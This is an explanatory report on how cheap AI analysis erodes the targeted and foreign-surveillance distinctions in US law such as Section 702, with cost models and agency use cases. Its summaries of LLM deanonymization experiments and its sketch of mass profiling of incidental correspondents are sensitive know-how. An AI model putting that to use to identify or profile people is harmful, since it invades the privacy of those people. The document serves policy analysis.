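# Targeted and Foreign Surveillance Exemptions When AI Makes It Cheap to Analyze Each Person

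## The two distinctions that surveillance rules rely on

Communications surveillance is the interception, storage and examination of people's messages, calls and related records by a government. Democracies permit it but restrict it, and the restrictions rely on two distinctions. The first is between targeted surveillance, which begins with a chosen person, and mass surveillance, which covers everyone on a network or in a place. The second is between foreign and domestic surveillance. Legislatures have generally regulated mass or domestic surveillance more strictly than targeted or foreign surveillance. An exemption is a category of surveillance that a law or company policy permits, or regulates less, because it is targeted, foreign or otherwise lawful. AI companies have included both distinctions in their terms of use for customers.

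The older of these rules were written when people had to read whatever an agency wanted to understand. The per-person analysis cost, which is the cost of reading and assessing one more person's data after an agency has acquired it, was high, and this limited how many people an agency could examine. Language models now do much of that reading cheaply. How much the exemptions still limit surveillance depends on exactly what they restrict. The best-documented example is Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants and with the compelled help of US companies.

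### What each line protects

A target is the person, group or entity whose communications an agency has decided to collect. A selector is an identifier, such as an email address or phone number, that the agency uses to collect the target's communications. Targeted collection starts from chosen selectors, however many there are. Bulk collection gathers large amounts of data without selectors that limit it to chosen targets.

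The concern behind this distinction predates electronic surveillance. British customs officers in the American colonies carried general warrants that let them search almost any house, and the drafters of the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution responded by requiring every warrant to describe the place to search and the things to seize. The distinction protects people whom nobody has a reason to watch, but only at the moment of collection. It also sets no maximum number of selectors, so an agency that uses a million is still doing targeted collection, as is one that uses a hundred.

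The distinction between foreign and domestic surveillance depends on two tests, one for status and one for location. U.S. persons are U.S. citizens, lawful permanent residents, and certain U.S. groups and companies. Under Section 702, the government cannot target a U.S. person anywhere or any person in the United States. An American living in Lisbon is therefore excluded by status and a Portuguese student in Ohio by location, while neither test excludes a Portuguese student in Lisbon.

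The reasons for this are partly constitutional and partly political. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not cover a search by US agents of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. The political reasons are that a government can prosecute and jail the people it rules, and that it has a motive to spy on those who might vote it out.

### From telegrams to phone records

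That political worry came from experience. In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee led by Frank Church documented that for three decades telegraph companies had given copies of international telegrams to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and to its predecessors. The NSA had also put civil rights and antiwar activists on watch lists, and the FBI had bugged Martin Luther King Jr.'s hotel rooms.

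Congress responded in 1978 by passing FISA, which created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC). According to the intelligence agencies' 2026 booklet *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, Title I requires the government to show the court probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent, and that such a power or agent is using the account in question or is about to. FISA dealt mainly with collection inside the United States. President Reagan set the rules for most other collection in 1981 through Executive Order 12333.

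After the al-Qaeda attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush signed a classified authorization for electronic surveillance without court orders. The NSA has used the case of the hijacker Khalid al-Midhar, who lived in California in early 2000, to explain the appeal of looser rules. *The National Security Agency* (2013), the agency's public defense of its programs, recounts that the NSA intercepted some of Midhar's conversations with a safe house in Yemen but had no indication that his phone was in San Diego. The agency therefore could not tell that the communication crossed the line between foreign and domestic.

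After concerns that it had never authorized the program, Congress passed a temporary law in August 2007 and replaced it in 2008 with Section 702, according to PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), a staff study from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. Under the 1978 law, taking a foreigner's email off a server in California could require an individual court order, because the collection happened on US soil. By 2008, much of the world's email was on servers in the US. Section 702 based the rule on where the person was instead of where the collection took place.

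In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists many secret documents. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, names Section 702 as the law behind many of those disclosures. The program that caused the most trouble at home, however, collected domestic data in bulk under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. From 2006, with FISC approval, phone companies gave the NSA records of calls to, from and within the United States. The records listed the numbers, date, time and duration of each call, but not its content or location data.

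That program protected people only by restricting searches. An analyst could start only from a "seed", such as a phone number, for which there was a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to a particular foreign terrorist organization, and technical controls let analysts see only the records that searches from approved seeds returned. In 2015 Congress decided that this was not enough and passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk program, left the records with the phone companies and required the government to request them by specific terms.

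Section 702 survived largely because it was treated as targeted rather than mass surveillance. PCLOB concluded in 2014 and again in 2023 that it was not a bulk program, because the agencies choose each target individually. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and added rules on searches and audits. The statute lapsed in June 2026, but existing court orders let collection continue until March 17, 2027.

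### Three regimes

American agencies therefore collect foreign intelligence under three main sets of rules, which differ a good deal in how much a judge sees.

| | Title I of FISA | Section 702 | Executive Order 12333 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who approves | A FISC judge, one target at a time | The FISC approves categories and procedures each year; NSA analysts approve the targets | The executive branch alone |
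| Who may be a target | Foreign powers and their agents, including U.S. persons and people in the US | Foreigners outside the US who are likely to have foreign intelligence | Foreign people and organizations, mostly outside the US |
| Bulk collection | No | No | Yes, for listed purposes |

One person can fall under all three surveillance authorities. The NSA may intercept a foreign arms dealer's radio traffic overseas under Executive Order 12333 and collect the same dealer's email from an American provider under Section 702. If the dealer flies to Chicago, Section 702 no longer applies, and the government needs a Title I order from a judge.

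Executive Order 12333 is the least familiar of the three, and the NSA called it the "foundational authority" for its work. The agency starts from a foreign person or organization with information that policymakers have asked for, maps whom the target talks to and takes orders from, identifies the networks that carry the messages, and looks for weaknesses in them. It can also collect messages between foreigners and people in the United States. To target an American abroad, the government generally needs an order from the FISC. Otherwise, the Secretary of Defense writes the rules for handling Americans' data and the Attorney General approves them. The NSA points to internal oversight by staff who do not do the collecting. The Intercept (2014) reported the American Civil Liberties Union's objection that programs under the order face "essentially no oversight from Congress or the courts", because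 the executive branch both issued the order and carries it out. The two positions are compatible, since the oversight the NSA describes takes place within the executive branch.

The main limit on bulk collection overseas is similar. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14086* (2022) gives priority to targeted collection and allows bulk collection only when an agency or an interagency committee decides that targeted methods cannot reasonably obtain the information. Agencies may use what they collect in bulk only for six purposes, including countering terrorism, espionage, weapons proliferation and cyberattacks. A president can add purposes, and can keep an addition secret if publishing it would endanger national security. The order also exempts data collected without selectors from these limits if an agency uses it only for the initial technical phase of a targeted operation and then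 deletes it. The order still improved protections for foreigners, since agencies must now apply the same retention periods to their personal information as to comparable information about Americans. A later president can revoke the order without asking Congress.

Agencies can also buy commercially available information, meaning data about people that is for sale to anyone, such as phone location records. Buying it requires neither a FISC order nor compelling a company to hand over data.

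### One target, from certification to report

Suppose Selim, a freight broker in Istanbul, arranges shipments for a firm that US agencies suspect of buying parts for a nuclear weapons program. He uses an American email service. One of the people he emails is Dana, who sells industrial valves in Ohio.

The process starts before Selim comes to the government's attention. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, send the FISC certifications, which authorize the use of Section 702 to collect particular kinds of foreign intelligence. There are currently four, covering foreign governments and related entities, counterterrorism, weapons proliferation and, since the 2024 renewal, international drug trafficking. The two officials also submit written procedures for targeting, querying and minimization (the handling of Americans'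 information). The court checks the package against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, reviews the agencies' compliance record and hears from at least one outside adviser. It has often made the government amend its procedures, but it does not rule on whether Selim may be targeted.

Analysts make that decision. A CIA officer, for example, proposes Selim's email address to the NSA, which handles all Section 702 targeting and has three specially trained analysts review every proposal. They must be satisfied that he is not a U.S. person, that he is probably outside the United States and that he is likely to possess, receive or communicate foreign intelligence on a certified topic. Nobody has to show that Selim did anything wrong. An honest broker who knew what was in the containers would qualify. The statute forbids reverse targeting, which here would mean picking Selim as a pretext for reading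 Dana's mail. The Justice Department reviews a record of every targeting decision.

The government next sends the email company a directive, which the company can challenge in the FISC, and the company hands over Selim's mail, including his exchange with Dana. Acquiring a non-target's communications because that person was in contact with a target is called incidental collection. The agencies get what Dana wrote to Selim but not what she wrote to her sister. They also may not collect a message between two non-targets that merely mentions Selim's address. The NSA stopped collecting such messages in 2017, and Congress banned the practice permanently in 2024.

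Incidental collection is not necessarily rare or unwanted. In 2009, the NSA was monitoring al-Qaeda in Pakistan when it noticed contact from someone in the United States. The FBI identified the person as Najibullah Zazi of Colorado, who later pleaded guilty to conspiring to bomb the New York subway. Three federal appeals courts have held that incidental collection of this kind needs no warrant. Nobody outside the agencies can tell how much of it there is, and the agencies admit in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* that they have not managed to produce an accurate estimate.

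Selim's mail is now in a database that analysts search with queries. A query searches data already collected, using a term such as a name or an email address. PCLOB describes a three-part test for queries. The analyst must intend to retrieve foreign intelligence, have a specific factual basis for thinking the search will probably do so, and design it to avoid retrieving unnecessary material. An analyst who types in Dana's address is making a U.S. person query, meaning one whose term identifies a U.S. person. Critics call this a backdoor search because it finds an American's messages without the individual order that the government would have needed to target her. These queries require extra approvals, and the longest-running dispute about the law is whether those approvals are enough.

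Minimization rules apply throughout. Only analysts with the right training may see the raw data, and the agencies must delete unminimized information after a set period. An analyst reporting on what Selim is shipping calls Dana "named U.S. person #1" unless a reader needs her identity to understand the intelligence or judge its importance. Prosecutors may use her messages against her only with the Attorney General's approval, and only in cases involving national security or certain other serious crimes.

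### What the hours did

The PCLOB staff repeat an argument that the board made unanimously in 2014, that Section 702 does not allow comprehensive monitoring of any American and so would be a poor tool for political abuses like those of the 1970s. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, takes nearly the opposite view. Her *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained* (2026) holds that the law has let the government evade privacy protections and spy on Americans. The board's argument is good as long as Dana knows few targets. If half her foreign customers were targets, the agencies would have a fair picture of her business life, and the argument would be much weaker. The definition of targeted collection does not specify how many of a person's contacts can be targets.

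Something similar is true of reading. In 2013 the NSA tried to reassure the public with figures. It said that the internet carried 1,826 petabytes a day, that it touched 1.6 percent of this, and that it selected 0.025 percent of what it touched for review. (The agency multiplied these percentages to get 0.00004 percent of world traffic, but the correct result is 0.0004 percent.) By these figures, it touched about 29 petabytes a day and selected about 7 terabytes, or one part in 4,000. Some of the gap presumably came from filters that discarded junk, and some from the number of people available to look, but the NSA did not say how much each contributed. No statute set this ratio, and none would have stopped the agency from reviewing ten times as much of what it had lawfully collected.

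The same goes for much of Selim's case. The rules cover who may be chosen for surveillance, what an analyst may search for and whose name may appear in a report. They do not limit how many people like Selim may be chosen, or how closely anyone may read each person's mail. For decades, the size of the workforce limited both without legislation. If the rules depended partly on limited analyst time to restrain surveillance, how much will they restrain it once that limit is gone?

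## What it costs to examine one person

Simple arithmetic connects analyst time to the number of people an agency can examine. The agency has a budget, and each additional person uses up some of it:

> people examined = budget ÷ (acquisition cost + analyst hours × hourly cost + tokens × token price)

Acquisition cost is what the agency pays to get one person's data, such as the legal work behind a court order or a phone company's fee. Analyst hours times hourly cost is the cost of having people read, translate and assess the data. Tokens times token price is the cost of machine reading. AI companies bill by the token, a fragment of text about three quarters of an English word long. The analyst and token costs together make up the per-person analysis cost. The formula leaves out fixed costs such as servers, which don't rise with each extra person.

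AI lets an agency replace analyst hours with tokens, and the savings depend on how many hours it can replace. AI's effect on the cost of acquisition is smaller and less certain, and acquisition had already become much cheaper for other reasons.

### The cost of following a car

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the government attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. All nine Supreme Court justices called this a Fourth Amendment search, but they disagreed about why. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion relied on the physical trespass of attaching the device. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, relied on how long the tracking lasted and what it would once have cost.

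Before computers, Alito wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Monitoring a car for four weeks would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, so the police would have done it only in an unusually important case. Largely for that reason, people expected the police not to record every movement of their cars. Alito concluded that long-term GPS tracking violated that expectation in most investigations. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed in a separate opinion, so five justices held this view.

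Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, calculated the figures that Alito did not give. They put an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour, including benefits, and counted only the costs that each additional investigation adds.

| Method | Average cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five cars with one agent in each | $275 | $184,800 |
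| One car with two agents following a radio beeper | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the carrier Sprint | $0.04 | $30 |

Nearly all of the cost difference is labor. Five cars take 3,360 agent-hours over 28 days, while the GPS device takes four, because two agents spend an hour installing it and two spend an hour removing it. The other $40 of the GPS cost is a subscription.

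Bankston and Soltani proposed a rule of thumb from these numbers: a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth or less of what the older one did. The rule fits the Court's decisions. Beepers, which the Court had allowed on public roads in the 1980s, cost a bit more than a third as much as the five cars. A beeper costs almost 300 times as much as GPS. Bankston and Soltani admitted that the factor of ten was somewhat arbitrary. An older objection, which the Court itself made in a beeper case, is that efficiency alone does not make policing unconstitutional. They replied that they welcome efficiency, but that a radical jump in police power without new legal limits upsets a balance the Fourth Amendment is supposed to preserve. Courts have not adopted the factor of ten, although the Supreme Court extended Alito's reasoning about cost to phone location records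 in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018).

The aftermath of *Jones* suggests that law can raise the cost of surveillance again. According to a news report that Bankston and Soltani cite, the FBI replaced GPS tracking in many cases with teams of six to eight agents.

But the high cost of surveillance mainly protected people the government had little interest in. The FBI still found the money to bug Martin Luther King Jr.'s hotel rooms. It's better to think of high cost as a limit on how many people the government can watch than as a safeguard for any particular dissident.

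The figures in the table cover the cost of getting the location data. Bankston and Soltani deliberately left out the cost of reviewing it. Four weeks of coordinates are of no use until someone works out where the driver sleeps and whom the driver visits. In 2014 a person usually did that analysis, so it had not become hundreds of times cheaper the way getting the data had.

### Finding the person behind an account

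Researchers have since measured how cheaply language models can do some of that analysis. In an early experiment, *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave models the posts of 520 Reddit users and asked for attributes such as location, occupation and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human labelers. The resulting profiles did not include names. AutoProfiler, a 2025 system by Du and colleagues, used four cooperating AI agents to extract such attributes with 85 to 92 percent accuracy, but people still had to search LinkedIn by hand to connect a profile to a person.

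Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated that last step. They collected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers already knew who each person was. A language model summarized each user's posts, and the researchers removed names, handles and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person, with the option of declining to answer.

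The agent correctly named 226 of the 338, or 67 percent, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt took minutes, while a human investigator could need hours. An attempt cost $1 to $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct identification, counting the failures. Lermen and colleagues stress that the agent used the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, and that the difference was the cost.

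These subjects were easier to find than most people, because people who post a LinkedIn address aren't trying to stay anonymous as carefully as they could. A more realistic test used interviews with 125 scientists that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published after removing some identifying details. Another researcher, Li, had already identified six people from 24 of these interviews. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 interviews in which scientists discussed past research. It named eleven people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they could not fully verify the matches.

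In their other experiments, the researchers looked for the Hacker News accounts matching 987 LinkedIn profiles in a pool of about 89,000. One model condensed each person's posts into a short biography, and software found the 100 accounts with the most similar biographies. A cheap model chose the most likely of these, and a more expensive one checked only that choice. When the researchers set the system to answer only if it was confident enough for 99 percent of its answers to be right, it found 45.1 percent of the accounts. An older statistical method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1 percent.

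A larger pool of accounts makes a person only somewhat harder to find. With 90 percent of its matches correct, the system found 68 percent of accounts in a pool of 1,000 and 55 percent in a pool of 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to 27 percent for a pool of 100 million, but that is so far beyond their data that it's only a rough guess. The amount of text matters more. In a Reddit test, they tried to match two sets of comments from the same person using only comments about movies. Again with 90 percent of matches correct, the system found 3.1 percent of users who had mentioned just one movie in both sets and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

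The method also does badly on some tasks. Lermen and colleagues cite work by Nyffenegger and colleagues in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymized court decisions.

The Consumer Federation of America (2026) and thirteen other groups have cited these results in the debate over Section 702. In a June letter to the leaders of the House judiciary and intelligence committees, they argued that AI makes it faster and cheaper to build detailed portraits of people. The groups claim that AI does in seconds what takes an investigator hours. The researchers reported minutes rather than seconds, but the difference hardly weakens the argument.

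The experiments are indirect evidence about intelligence work, because they used public posts and because an agency that targets Selim already has his email address. But the analyst examining him also spends much of the work building a profile, searching for related information and judging whether it fits. The experiments' figure of a few dollars per person is the best public measurement of what those tasks cost when a machine does them.

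### What the tokens cost now

That estimate of a few dollars is probably out of date. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, covering mathematics, science and games such as chess, fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

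Prices fall fastest, by about 75-fold a year, just after models first reach a given level of performance, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Summarizing email is not a new ability, so the slower rate may be the better guide for surveillance. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what customers pay. Nils Lehr, commenting on their post, added that investors are covering large losses at AI companies, so a subsidy that could end may explain part of the decline.

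AI companies charge separately for input, the text a model reads, and output, the text it writes. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna, which costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, as Franzen reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026). The company's mid-priced GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10, and its top public model costs $8 and $40, according to a price tracker's pages *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at $4 and $20 from December 1, double its promotional price in November. Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing* offers half price to customers who can wait for their results and send work in batches.

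### A worked example

Suppose an agency wants to examine all 349,823 Section 702 targets in the official count, treating each as one person. Assume it already has their data, each person's file is a million tokens long, and a human analyst would spend 20 hours on each file at $75 an hour. That wage is close to Bankston and Soltani's $50 adjusted for a dozen years of inflation.

Analysts would cost $1,500 for each person examined, or about $525 million in total. The work would take about seven million hours, a year's work for about 3,500 analysts. At $1 per million tokens, a model would read everything for about $350,000.

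The comparison understates what it would cost for an analyst to read everything. A million tokens is around 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute, so an analyst who spends 20 hours is skimming. The comparison also leaves out the cost of checking the model's output, and an agency would presumably want people to review the files the model flags. If the model flags 1 percent of the files and an analyst spends 20 hours on each, the review costs about $5.2 million, or fifteen times as much as the machine reading.

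The next table shows the cost under different assumptions. The rows that name an OpenAI model use the list prices above and assume that the model also writes 10,000 tokens of notes on each person.

| How the agency examines 349,823 people | Machine reading | Analysts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analysts spend 20 hours on everyone | none | $525 million | $525 million |
| Model at $1 per million tokens, no review | $0.35 million | none | $0.35 million |
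| Model at $1, analysts spend 20 hours on 1% | $0.35 million | $5.2 million | $5.6 million |
| GPT-6 Luna, 20 hours on 1% | $0.04 million | $5.2 million | $5.3 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 20 hours on 1% | $2.9 million | $5.2 million | $8.2 million |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, 2 hours on 1% | $0.7 million | $0.5 million | $1.3 million |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, 20 hours on 10% | $0.7 million | $52 million | $53 million |
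| GPT-6.2 Sol, 1 hour on everyone | $0.7 million | $26 million | $27 million |

Suppose the model flags 1 percent of files and analysts spend 20 hours on each. Astra's tokens cost 80 times as much as Luna's, but using Astra raises the total cost by only about half. The share of people flagged and the hours spent on each flag affect the total far more, which is one reason the rate of false alarms is important. At Luna's price, review costs more than machine reading once the model flags more than about one person in 14,000.

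Review is now most of the cost, so even a much lower token price would barely change the total. If the $1 price fell 13-fold in the next year, the total would drop from $5.6 million to about $5.3 million.

The formula also shows how many people an agency can examine on a fixed budget. With $525 million, an agency relying on analysts alone can examine about 350,000 people. If a model reads everything at $1 a person and analysts review 1 percent, the average cost is $16 per person and the same money covers about 33 million people. That is a 94-fold increase, well above Bankston and Soltani's factor of ten. Their rule wouldn't settle anything for Section 702, however, because they limited it to location tracking and the Fourth Amendment mostly doesn't protect foreigners abroad. An argument from cost could help Dana, as an American, more than it could help Selim.

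### Where people are still the bottleneck

The 94-fold figure assumes that analysts never look at 99 percent of the files. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) studied propagandists who write social media posts, and assumed that a person would check every draft and throw away the bad ones. A human-written post cost about 44 cents on average, and the model's share of the cost was about one cent. Because of the human checking, even a highly reliable model cut total costs by at most about 70 percent, so the same budget would cover a little over three times as many posts.

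If an agency's rules required an analyst to spend one hour on every person, the cost per person would be about $76, and the $525 million would cover around 7 million people. That is still 20 times as many as before, but far fewer than 33 million. A law requiring human review of everyone would deliberately raise the cost. Agencies that let the model decide whom to ignore save far more money, but nobody notices what the model misses.

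Under Section 702, three NSA analysts review each proposed target before any reading begins. If writing and reviewing a proposal took four hours in total, the cost would be $300 per target and about $105 million for all targets, nearly 20 times the $5.6 million for machine reading and review. The actual number of hours isn't public, and AI could shorten the drafting. But as long as people have to review each target, choosing one will have a minimum cost that cheaper reading doesn't reduce.

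A Title I order probably has a much higher minimum cost, because government lawyers have to show probable cause to a judge. If that took 100 hours at $75 an hour, the order would cost $7,500, and cutting the 20 hours of reading to almost nothing would save only about a sixth of the total. Cheaper analysis therefore does little to expand surveillance when a court has to approve each person first.

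Getting access to data can also remain expensive. If Selim used a messaging app that encrypted everything between his phone and the recipient's, the email company's servers would not help, and an agency might have to break into the phone. That takes specialists, and cheap AI analysis doesn't help until they succeed. This cost may be falling too. Lermen and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues, who argue that language models change the economics of hacking by letting attackers tailor an attack to each user.

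Translation probably limits agencies less than it used to. An agency that once needed a cleared Turkish speaker to read Selim's mail can now give it to a model that reads Turkish, and pay for tokens instead of analyst hours. The same goes for phone calls, since Google Cloud charges the same rate per token for audio as for text, images and video. Agencies will probably still need people for rare dialects, bad recordings and slang a group has invented. Models are also likely to miss these without anyone noticing.

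The formula also leaves out fixed costs. An agency can't send classified data to a company's ordinary servers, so it has to pay for secure ones or run models itself. Musser thought it reasonable that a large operation running its own model could keep the cost per token within ten times what the big companies charge. At ten times Sol's price, reading all 349,823 files would cost about $7.3 million, which is still small compared with $525 million. Musser's method for finding when a fixed cost pays for itself also works here: the fixed cost is divided by the savings per person, which is $1,500 minus $16. A $50 million secure installation would pay for itself after about 34,000 people, less than a tenth of the number of targets. A large intelligence agency would easily examine that many people, but a small police department probably wouldn't.

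### More people or more about each person

An agency that saves money on reading can examine more people or learn more about the same people. The history of location tracking suggests that cheap methods spread. Bankston and Soltani cite a survey of more than 70 law enforcement agencies in which 83 percent used GPS to track suspects. In a 2007 case, Judge Richard Posner had worried that the technology made wholesale surveillance possible, and compared it to "hiring another 10 million police officers" to follow every vehicle in the country.

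AI customers have often chosen depth. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the cost of running the most capable models rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as the price of a given level of performance fell, because the models got larger and did more reasoning on each task. No comparable figures are public for intelligence agencies, but agencies could reasonably do the same and spend the whole $1,500 on each target. At Sol's prices, that would buy about 700 full readings of a million-token file, each to look for something different. It could buy many more if the provider kept the file in memory between questions, because rereading stored text costs a twentieth as much as the first reading.

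Reading one person's communications, though, also reveals information about others. Suppose Selim's million tokens are his correspondence with 50 people, at 20,000 tokens each. A model that reads his file also reads everything Dana wrote to him. The agency could get a 750-word profile of each correspondent by paying only for the extra writing, about 50 cents for all 50 at Sol's price. Doing this for every target would cost about $175,000 and produce 17.5 million profiles, though some would describe the same person. None of these people would have to be targets, so the agency would pay nothing to acquire their messages and no analyst would have reviewed the decision to collect them.

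## How agencies use AI on the data they hold

To produce those profiles, an agency has to turn recordings and foreign-language messages into English text, work out which records belong to the same person, summarize each person's file and decide whose file an analyst should open first. Linguists, clerks and analysts did this work before language models existed. An agency can also have an AI agent, a model that uses tools and chooses its own next step, do the work by running one search after another.

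Civilian agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes the immigration enforcement agency ICE, have to publish inventories of their AI systems. Intelligence agencies don't, so the evidence about the NSA and the CIA comes mostly from officials' speeches and press reports. Immigration enforcement is domestic work under different legal rules, but DHS's entries are the clearest public descriptions of the individual steps in analyzing data with AI.

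### The steps in order

AI is first used to transcribe recorded calls and translate foreign-language calls and messages into English. Linguists used to translate the calls themselves and had time for only some of them, while a model can process them all. The CIA tested 300 AI projects over a year, some of them in translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. These tests don't show that analysts rely on the results.

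DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* describes software from Palantir, a data analysis company, that ICE has used since May 2025 to process tips submitted online. A language model writes a short English summary of each tip, whatever its original language, and analysts can click a button to translate a longer summary. ICE staff used to review and sort the tips by hand.

The next step is entity matching, which means deciding whether records in different databases describe the same person. Selim might appear as a name in a shipping register, an email address in Section 702 data and a phone number in call records. A matching system takes in these records and returns a match, often with a probability. People used to compare names, birth dates and addresses themselves, or write fixed rules for software to follow. The Hacker News experiments showed that a model can do much of this matching from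 writing alone.

ICE's tool for finding people's addresses, ELITE, also comes from Palantir. According to DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, language models extract addresses from documents such as rap sheets and warrants. Officers used to do this by reading the documents themselves. They now review the leads and decide which ones to act on. ICE began using the tool in June 2025.

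404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, a news report that draws on internal ICE material and an official's sworn testimony, describes a tool called ELITE. It maps potential deportation targets, opens a dossier on each person and gives a confidence score for the person's current address. Some of the addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services. ICE uses the map to find places where many people it might detain could be.

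The two accounts are compatible, because DHS describes what the language models do inside ELITE and 404 Media describes what officers do with the whole tool. But DHS's narrow description affects how much scrutiny ELITE receives. The government applies stricter scrutiny to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that DHS gave that label to 35 law enforcement uses in its 2025 inventory. DHS decided that ELITE didn't qualify, because the models only produce addresses and officers check them. That is a fair description of the models, but a map of addresses can still determine which neighborhood officers go to. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* adds the objection that a confidence score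 may not amount to the probable cause an arrest requires.

Once an agency has gathered one person's records, a model can read all of them and write a page about that person. Analysts used to read or skim the file and write the page themselves. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) describes an early test in which Microsoft's Copilot summarized a handbook and a mission report well, and kept the essential points when asked for different lengths. When the researchers repeated a conversation on another day, though, Copilot's suggestions changed for no apparent reason. Copilot was then running on GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old. Newer models write better summaries, but it is still a problem if two analysts can get different accounts of the same person from the same file.

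Ranking uses summaries or scores to sort people or messages by apparent importance. Supervisors and analysts used to do the sorting, often based on a tip or a hunch. ICE's tip software recommends a category for each tip from a fixed list, so that staff can get to the urgent ones first. ICE also has a "Hurricane Score", which Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security* describes as part of a detention scoring program. Ranking only changes the order of the files, but if analysts have time for just the top 1 percent, that order determines whose files they open.

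An agent can combine all of these steps. Suppose an analyst asks an agent who supplies Selim's valves. The agent searches his mail and finds Dana, searches shipping records for her company, finds a new phone number there and looks for that number in call records. Analysts used to have to think of each search, type it and read the results themselves, so following every lead took too long. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a *Texas Law Review* article, explains how modern search engines use language models and applies this to Section 702. A keyword search for "valve" would miss a message about "the fittings we talked about", but a model that searches by meaning could find it. There is no public confirmation that any agency runs agents on Section 702 data.

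### What the intelligence agencies have disclosed

NSA officials have talked about AI without naming the systems that analysts use. In August 2026 Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, said it had used AI in various forms for decades and wanted "access to all the models", but he didn't say which ones it was using, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). A month later David Imbordino, who leads the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said the agency was looking at how AI could let it "triage so much more". Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) quotes him as expecting analysts to evaluate scattered pieces of information much faster than with current methods, which can take days or weeks. He was describing a plan and gave no date for it.

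In the best-known press report on the NSA's use of AI, current and former officials told *The New York Times* that the agency was experimenting with versions of Anthropic's Mythos model to test the defenses of US military networks and look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Nothing in the report suggests that the NSA uses Mythos to read intercepted messages.

CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said in April 2026 that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written with no human involvement. Ellis also announced plans to build AI "co-workers" into all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years and, eventually, to have officers run teams of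 agents. He said the co-workers would help with basic tasks and leave the thinking to analysts. One report shows that the CIA can do this, but it is little evidence of how often the agency does it or how good the results are.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has mostly described uses of AI that have little to do with surveillance. In June 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, as director, said AI had helped her office release tens of thousands of pages about the Kennedy assassinations. According to MeriTalk, a group in her office also used AI to sort open-source material faster than analysts could. CIO Dive reported that the intelligence agencies had deployed a chatbot across their enterprise. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the office was still writing a policy framework and standards to speed up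 adoption.

Commercial language models have been on classified networks for about two years. According to Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, Anthropic made Claude available in late 2024 on a Palantir platform that could hold information up to the "secret" level. By public accounts, it was the first large language model on classified systems. Secret is the middle of three classification levels, and much of what the NSA intercepts is classified above it. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that US forces used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

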